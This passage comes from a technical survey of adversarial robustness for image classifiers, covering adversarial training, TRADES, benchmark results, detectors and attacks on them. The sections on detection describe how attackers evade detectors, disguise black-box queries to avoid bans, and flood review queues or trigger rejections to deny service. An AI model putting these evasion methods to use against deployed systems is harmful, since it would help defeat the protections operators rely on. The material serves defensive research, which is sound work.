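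2. The gradient at the altered image shows that the loss falls at a rate of 0.505 as b rises and 0.040 as w rises.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, b rises to −0.0495 and w to 1.004.
4. The altered image now scores 0.031, so the classifier answers "edge". The defender discards the altered image and attacks again at the next step, because the updated model may have different weak points.

The update also caused an error on a clean image. The image has 0.535 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and its correct label is "flat". Its score rose from −0.03 to 0.021, so the classifier now wrongly labels it "edge". If the training set also contains this image, training on it will push b back down. No choice of w and b can classify both images correctly under every attack at ε = 0.03, because the attacker can lower D to 0.08 for the edge image and raise it to 0.19 for the flat image.

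### Why the result carries no guarantee

PGD returns one altered image, and its loss can be smaller than the maximum over S(x). The defender is therefore minimising a lower bound on the worst loss. Suppose PGD finds a loss of 0.4 when another image in S(x) has a loss of 2.3. Training can reduce the 0.4 to almost zero and leave the 2.3 unchanged. A guarantee would require an upper bound on the worst loss, which training for provable bounds uses.

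Training can also mask gradients, so PGD alone is a poor check on the result. Gonçalves and colleagues proposed an add-on that rescales values inside the network. In a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Two older add-ons in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, were more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack.

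### TRADES and its weight

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts. The first is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The second is the share that it gets right but for which it mislabels at least one version within S(x). For a model with 90% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy, the parts are 10% and 35%.

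Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ].

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output within the ball, without using the correct label. The weight β sets how much a change in the output matters compared with a wrong answer.

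Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst altered one, with two labels to choose from. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. A useless model that always answers 50–50 has a first term of 0.693 and a divergence of zero. With β at 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.69, so the first model has the lower loss. With β at 6, they are 1.46 and 0.69, so the useless model has the lower loss. A real model can do better than always answering 50–50, but a large β still pushes it towards outputs that change little when the image is altered.

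On RobustBench, TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' original model, with the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. But the two methods had almost equal robust accuracy in the canary audit. A larger β does not always increase robustness. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Earlier researchers had found β = 5 best for convolutional networks. Talluri also cites work showing that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

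### What raised robust accuracy

These RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10, all at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, show most of the progress. The networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width.

| Year | Network | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
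| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two rows for 2020 come from the same paper and use the same architecture, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of more data, which added almost nine points of robust accuracy and six of clean accuracy. Synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's own training set did nearly as well without any new photographs. The quality of those images seems to matter as much as their number, since the 2023 model used half as many as the 2021 one and scored more than four points higher on both measures. Other training details had also changed,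 so better images may not explain the whole gain.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another. They tested it with 40-step PGD. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with only CIFAR-10's own images to 94.40% with 90% synthetic images, and robust accuracy rose from 56.85% to 73.77%.

Larger models help as well. In one 2021 paper, three networks each trained with 100 million synthetic images reached robust accuracies of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best models are often very large and were trained by industrial laboratories on big computing budgets.

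### The current leaders

In April 2026, the 2024 model in the table, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), ranked first on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 board. The same model with MeanSparse, an added operation that removes small variations in the network's internal values, ranked second. MeanSparse would have ranked first under AutoAttack alone, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but an adaptive attack using a smooth stand-in for the operation cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the model without it. The apparent gain from MeanSparse also disappeared under a suitable attack in two other cases. Robust accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94% on another CIFAR-10 model, compared with 71.07% without the operation, and from 44.78% to 42.25% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, compared with 42.66% without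 it.

To limit such surprises, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. This excludes most detectors and repair methods, so its leaderboard mainly compares ways of training.

The largest of Wu and colleagues' vision transformers isn't on the April leaderboard, although its published accuracy of 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack would make it competitive.

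### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an undefended model would achieve. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tracks, taking most of the undefended results from Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores. For each robust model, he computed the gap in clean accuracy to the best undefended model, to the median one and to the median of the top ten, with and without models that had used extra data. He also compared it with the best undefended model of its publication year and with an undefended model of the same architecture. The last comparison covers 184 models, but for 94 of them he used a related architecture because nobody had published a score for the exact one.

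| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below best undefended | Points below matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

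These averages include years of leaderboard entries, some of them failures. The largest CIFAR-10 gap, 54.77 points, is for a five-layer network trained for provable bounds, and four other entries have less than 2% robust accuracy. The best models are more relevant to a defender choosing one today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity track average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best undefended model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top ten are still 21.21 points behind.

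Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, against 99.5% clean accuracy for the best undefended model. The 75.28% is the AutoAttack figure, which the adaptive attack later reduced. That attack doesn't affect the 5.9-point gap in clean accuracy, but much of the gap comes from comparing different architectures. For the WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses an undefended accuracy of 96.00% from the architecture's original paper, while RobustBench's own undefended copy has 94.78%. A robust version from 2023 has 92.44%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.6 or 2.3 points, depending on the baseline. Even this comparison is imperfect, because only the robust version had 20 million synthetic images as extra training data.

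Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. The best undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while Bartoldson and colleagues' model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as an error on an unaltered one, the threshold drops to about one input in 1,270.

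### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data no training method could avoid the loss of accuracy. They construct a simple case with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

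With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Measured in the direction of the correct label, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1/30. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign, so the classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

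No classifier can get both results. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a clean −1 input, so only the strong feature distinguishes them. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature over the weak ones to get attacked +1 inputs right, and it will then get clean inputs wrong whenever the strong feature is misleading. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. A clean accuracy of 99% thus limits robust accuracy to 19%. More training data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

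The argument requires that an attacker can make inputs of one class look like typical inputs of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* and found that the classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels is about 0.21 apart in the l-infinity norm. Perturbations of up to 8/255 could make two images identical only if they were within about 0.063 of each other, so some classifier could label every image in the dataset correctly under all such perturbations. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data.

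The two toy images from the training example show the limits of this reply. Their left pixels are 0.6 and 0.535, a difference of 0.065, so balls of radius 0.03 around the images do not overlap. A classifier that answers "edge" whenever the left pixels exceed 0.5675 can be robust on both, although no classifier that uses only D can. However, it would also call a uniformly bright picture an edge, so it is a poor edge detector. Separation proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the given images, but not that training can find one that also works on new images.

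Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. They argue that requiring the same output everywhere in the ball is too strict, because the correct probabilities may change a little from point to point. They train the model to match those probabilities instead. Results on RobustBench offer modest support for this approach. Compared with another method that also used a million synthetic images, theirs had higher clean and robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 (88.61% and 61.04% against 87.33% and 60.73%). On the larger WideResNet-70-16, its clean accuracy was half a point higher, but its robust accuracy was almost a point lower.

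Better data has had a much larger effect. It raised both clean and robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiment and in the two 2020 models above. Much of the gap measured in earlier years therefore came from a shortage of data. VanillaBench cannot show whether the rest is unavoidable, because a gap between existing models would appear either way.

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and larger models could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it is

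loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. After converting loss to accuracy, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%.

People seem to reach about the same limit. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the group's best model, and estimated human accuracy at around 90%. For roughly one image in ten, the original label no longer fitted what people saw. This complicates the argument from separated classes, because a change within 8/255 can stop a photograph from looking like its class even when photographs of other classes are far away. A robust accuracy of 100% would therefore be the wrong target at this radius. The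 best models are still about 16 points below the human figure, so invalid images explain only part of their errors.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. The researchers changed random noise until a network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in between about 10 and 20, depending on the measure. A class that fills nearly the whole space of images will lie close to almost any picture, which would make adversarial examples easy to find. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the images varied in fewer directions, but even for the most robust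 networks, the images varied in far more directions than real photographs do.

The method may account for some of that correlation. The search starts from noise that varies in every direction, and a tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its images will keep nearly all of the noise's variation. Making a robust network confident takes larger changes, which leave less of that variation.

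### Outside the trained norm and budget

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% robust accuracy for any ε below 1. Once ε exceeds 1, the attacker can reverse that feature's sign, and robust accuracy drops to zero. Real models usually decline more gradually, but Mądry and colleagues found a sharp drop in their model for handwritten digits just beyond 0.3, the radius used in training. A defender who is unsure what radius the attacker will use should therefore measure accuracy over a range of radii.

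Changing an attack's norm can reduce a model's accuracy as much as increasing the attack's budget. In Talluri's tests, models trained against l-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. Talluri also cites a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could pick the most damaging combination for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

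Robustness to small alterations does not ensure robustness to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the benchmark's full set of corruptions. An operator who expects fog should still test for it separately.

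A defender can also train on alterations that no norm ball describes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half the images used to retrain a ResNet-50 image classifier. Retraining made the models more robust to patterns of new shapes but not to patterns in new colours. Six people tested on one of the harder patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity, so the pictures were still recognisable.

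Larger models and more training data give some protection against such visible changes, but not much. Across 36 models without this special training, Zimmerli and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of data alone. The attacks did not use the models' gradients, and an attacker who used them would probably succeed more often.

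### What training costs

Each training step includes an attack, and with a ten-step PGD attack it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Larger models and hundreds of millions of synthetic images increase the computation further. Their best model took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, for a task of sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

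Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer was less extreme but still took a lot of compute to train. They report 3.18 training steps per second on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. If each of the model's 10,000 epochs covers 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, training took about 43 hours. By the same estimate, their smaller model, trained for a fifth as many epochs, took under three hours on the same hardware. It reached 71.31% robust accuracy, compared with 74.97% for the larger model.

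Defenders can avoid some of this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to choose better combinations of model size and data, and matched the previous best result with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when classifying. A defender can also download most of the leading models from RobustBench, but these models recognise only the benchmark's classes and resist only the alterations used in training. Anyone with a different task or attacker still has to do at least some adversarial training.

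## Detecting and rejecting altered inputs

A detector usually leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can avoid most of that training. It computes a score for each input, and the system rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from statistics of the input, the classifier's internal activations, a comparison of the classifier's predictions on the input and on a simplified copy, or the history of a user's queries. Most published detectors have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare.

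### Setting the threshold

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial examples has a false-negative rate of 10%. Moving the detector's threshold for flagging an input lowers one rate and raises the other.

Defenders often set the threshold using clean inputs alone. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 clean inputs and place the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. This requires no assumptions about the attack, but it is imprecise, since ten in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) set their threshold so that at most 5% of clean images would exceed it, yet their ImageNet detector flagged 8.33% of held-out clean images. The false-negative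 rate can only be measured by testing the detector against attacks, so it can rise when someone finds a better attack than those tested.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are real. Catching every attack would barely help, because only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real, which is still under 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, as the table shows for a detector that still catches 90% of attacks.

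| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 557 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

In practice, a stricter limit on false alarms also means catching fewer attacks.

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, which hides how many alarms would be false if attacks were rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), on models that take both images and text, uses such a test set with a target false-positive rate of 2%, and reports precision, the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught 90% of attacks with a 2% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97.8% on a balanced test set, but only 0.45% if one input in 10,000 were an attack.

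### Statistics of the input

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most to least variation. The defender runs the analysis on clean training images and expresses each new image as a weighted sum of those directions. Clean images hardly vary in the last directions but adversarial examples often do, so the defender flags an image if its weights on those directions are unusually large.

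Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this difference on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and traced it to the images' borders. MNIST centres each digit in a frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last directions consist mainly of these pixels, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. The detector therefore relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, and there was no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by not changing the image along the last directions.

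### Internal activations

A classifier's last hidden layer, the one before its output, tends to give similar values for images of the same class. Feinman and colleagues used this in a detector based on kernel density estimation:

1. Classify the input x and call the predicted label t.
2. Record the last hidden layer's values, h(x).
3. Compare them with the values h(s) for each training image s labelled t, and average exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²) over those images, where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
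4. Flag x if the average is below the threshold.

Suppose σ is 1 and only two training images have the predicted label. A clean input at distances 0.5 and 1 from them scores 0.57. An altered input at distances 2 and 2.5 scores 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 separates the two inputs.

Real adversarial examples don't always end up so far away. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of them got higher density scores than the clean images they came from, so the detector was useless there even against an attacker who didn't know about it. The detector worked on MNIST until they added a penalty for low density to the attack's loss. The modified attack evaded it, but the average l2 distance from the original images rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes.

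### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a small alteration depends on fine detail that the correct label does not need, so removing detail should change the prediction for an adversarial example much more than for a clean image. Their CIFAR-10 detector works as follows:

1. Make three copies of the image. One has fewer colour levels (32 per channel instead of 256), one replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block, and one averages similar patches.
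2. Run the classifier on the original and on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Take the largest of the three totals and reject the image if it exceeds 1.1402. Otherwise return the label for the original.

Suppose the classifier has three possible labels and gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the original image and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for the most different copy. The score is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.40, so the system rejects the image. If the copy's probabilities were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the score would be 0.40 and the system would accept the image.

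Against eleven attacks not designed to evade the detector, this approach caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. It did worst against one of the simplest attacks, the one-step method behind the panda example, and caught only 20.8% of its successful examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack's changes are too large for squeezing to remove.

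Attackers who took the detector into account did much better. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes a search for images to which the classifier gives the same wrong label before and after squeezing, and concludes that the defence was ineffective. Xu and colleagues then ran that attack against a stricter version of their MNIST detector. It succeeded on 68% of images, often with obvious distortion. When they clipped the changes to an l-infinity distance of 0.3, only 1% of the attacks still worked. But clipping a finished attack is a weak test, because it doesn't involve searching for the best alteration within that limit. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported getting past the detector with little visible distortion by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

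Xu and colleagues also tried randomising the cutoff used to reduce the colour levels. This lowered the unclipped attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose to 46.5% when the attack targeted three possible cutoffs at once.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the two based on principal components and kernel density. They used an attack that looks for the smallest l2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

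- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute on different data, attacks that, and hopes the result transfers.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's parameters and attacks it together with the classifier.

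Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Metzen and colleagues' detecting network, for example, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks, but against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Withholding the parameters from the attacker did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute for one detector on the other half of the data and attacked the substitute, and 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original, with changes only 4% larger than for an undefended model.

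The most resistant detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining the classifier and detector into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then looked for images to which several fixed versions of the randomised network would all give the same wrong label, and 98% of these evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10, the successful attack needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

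The study covered only two small datasets and the detectors available in 2017, so it does not prove that detection is impossible. Carlini and Wagner did conclude from it that no known property reliably separates adversarial examples from natural images. They recommended that researchers test detectors against adaptive attacks, use datasets other than MNIST, and report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) described a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

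### Recent detectors under adaptive attack

Two detectors from autumn 2026 came with adaptive tests. One of them, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), addresses the problem that detectors using internal activations stop working when the defender replaces the classifier. Detection is commonly measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors moved to a new classifier without adjustment averaged 0.299, while GraphRectify, which retrains only the parts that connect the detector to the new classifier, averaged 0.877. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify made the right decision 71% of the time.

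The attacks behind these figures may have been too weak. They used the sum of the classifier's and detector's losses, with fixed equal weights, which is not a consistent loss in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. GraphRectify also did better against longer attacks, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. Its ROC-AUC was 0.836 under a one-step attack, 0.874 under 20 steps and 0.912 under 100.

The other detector is more convincing. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the original classifier and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to correctly label adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. They set a separate threshold for each label so that the verifier would flag about 5% of clean inputs, then attacked both networks together at an l-infinity radius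 of 8/255. In the table, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 21.5% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 29.0% |

Four older types of detector each missed between 97% and 100% of adversarial examples from an attack designed against it. The verifier did clearly better but still missed more than half. Two other l-infinity attacks not used in training gave nearly the same results. An l2 attack with a radius of 3 got past the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 38% of the time on STL-10. That radius is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so this was a harsh test.

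Nearly all of the improvement came from adversarial training. Without it, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. The training also reduced the verifier's clean accuracy to 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. This detector therefore doesn't avoid the drawbacks of robust classification, which fits Tramèr's result that detection is nearly as hard.

### The history of a user's queries

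A detector can also look for the queries an attacker makes while searching for an adversarial example. Black-box attackers cannot compute gradients, so many estimate them by querying the model with slightly different versions of an image. If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns very little from each query and may need thousands. These queries can stand out because ordinary users rarely send thousands of near-copies of one image.

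Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this difference:

1. A small network converts each query into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to an image and to shifted, rotated or brightened copies of it.
2. The system finds the 50 most similar queries in the user's stored history and averages their distances from the new one.
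3. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the query, clears the history and bans the account. The researchers chose the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone sent them in random order.

One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial example and raised 288 alarms. This is about one alarm every 51 queries, the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attack still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed nearly 300 accounts. Chen and colleagues then tried disguising the queries, for example by randomly changing their brightness. The most effective disguise used a trained network to make the queries look different from one another, and reduced alarms to 97 per adversarial example. An attacker could instead avoid bans by sending enough unrelated queries to push the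 suspicious ones out of the detector's history. With a history of 10,000 queries and a price of $1.50 per thousand queries, Chen and colleagues estimated that this would raise the cost of an adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

This kind of detector can't stop an attacker who builds adversarial examples on their own copy of the model and sends only the finished result. Banning accounts deters only attackers for whom new accounts are expensive. The system in *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with those from all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. The paper reports that no attack tried against the system succeeded.

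*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a later attack that defeated both of these designs and the two other query-history detectors it was tested on. The attack uses rejections and bans to learn how far apart two queries must be to pass, then spaces its queries accordingly and replaces any that are still rejected. A defender can respond by also flagging queries that are less similar, but this catches more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that show the trade-off between missing attacks and flagging honest users.

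Honest users sometimes send similar images, such as successive stills from a security camera. Chen and colleagues' estimate of 0.1% false positives doesn't cover such users, because it is based on CIFAR-10, whose images are mostly unlike one another. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that camera stills caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. They added a second check on whether the model's probabilities for a series of similar queries depend on the earlier ones, as they do when an attacker uses previous answers to adjust each query. In one test, the combined detector flagged none of the harmless sequences. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but that attack targets only the similarity check, so this was not an adaptive test of the whole system.

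### What follows an alarm

Once a system has rejected an input, a person or another system has to decide what to do with it. A human reviewer can often supply the right label without noticing the manipulation, since an imperceptibly altered image of a panda still looks like a panda. This works less well for malware, where the reviewer has to analyse the file. Workload is usually the bigger problem. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 10,089 alarms in the example above require 84 hours of work per million inputs.

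When nobody can respond in time, the system needs a safe fallback. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base. The fallback could also be a second classifier. An attacker may then trigger the detector on purpose to reach it, so the second classifier needs to be at least as robust as the first.

Alarms from query histories allow a slower response, because they can come before the attacker has found a working adversarial example. The operator can investigate or ban the account. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. For example, banning accounts only at certain query counts, each 10% higher than the last, would give attackers at most 10% more queries.

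Rejection also gives attackers a way to deny service to others. Causing a rejection can be easier than causing a chosen wrong answer, since the attacker only has to make an input look suspicious. A pattern on a road sign could make every passing automated car hand control to its driver, even if no car misreads the sign. If a defence checks queries against a history shared by all users, as Blacklight does, an attacker could get another person's query rejected by sending near-copies of the picture in advance.

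An attacker can also trigger more alarms than the staff can review. Suppose the service in the earlier example, which receives a million inputs a day, can review 12,000 alarms a day, normally enough to cover all 10,089. If an attacker adds 20,000 harmless inputs that trigger the detector, the staff can review only about 40% of the alarms and will see about 36 of the 90 real attacks the detector caught. The operator must then either accept the unreviewed inputs, including the other 54 attacks, or reject them all and turn away thousands of honest users.

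Lee and colleagues tested their detector against one form of flooding, in which an attacker sends many copies of an image with random noise added. Blacklight flagged these sequences, but the second check correctly cleared them because the probabilities showed no trend. A detector that scores each input separately cannot check for a trend. Its operator can limit how many alarms from one account go to review, but an attacker can get around this limit by using many accounts.

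## Checking a detection claim against results on classification

A proper test of a detector needs an attack designed for it, which takes time and skill. A theorem Tramèr proved in 2022 gives a much quicker check. Anyone with a detector that works against alterations up to a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that works up to ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to run. A claim about a detector therefore implies a claim about a classifier, which is easier to judge because researchers have a better idea of how robust classifiers can be.

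Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier achieves 90% robust accuracy at an l-infinity distance of 4/255, and the second is that a detector achieves 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier of the time trained without outside data reached only about 79% at 4/255. The second claim implies the first, even though it sounds more modest because detection has a reputation for being easier.

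### From a detector to a classifier

Robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs x for which a detector does not meet the requirement set out in the first section, because it either fails to label x correctly or accepts some x′ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Robust accuracy with detection is 100% minus this risk.

The classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

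1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector keeps its promise for x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

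d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ is also correct. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input for which the detector is robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

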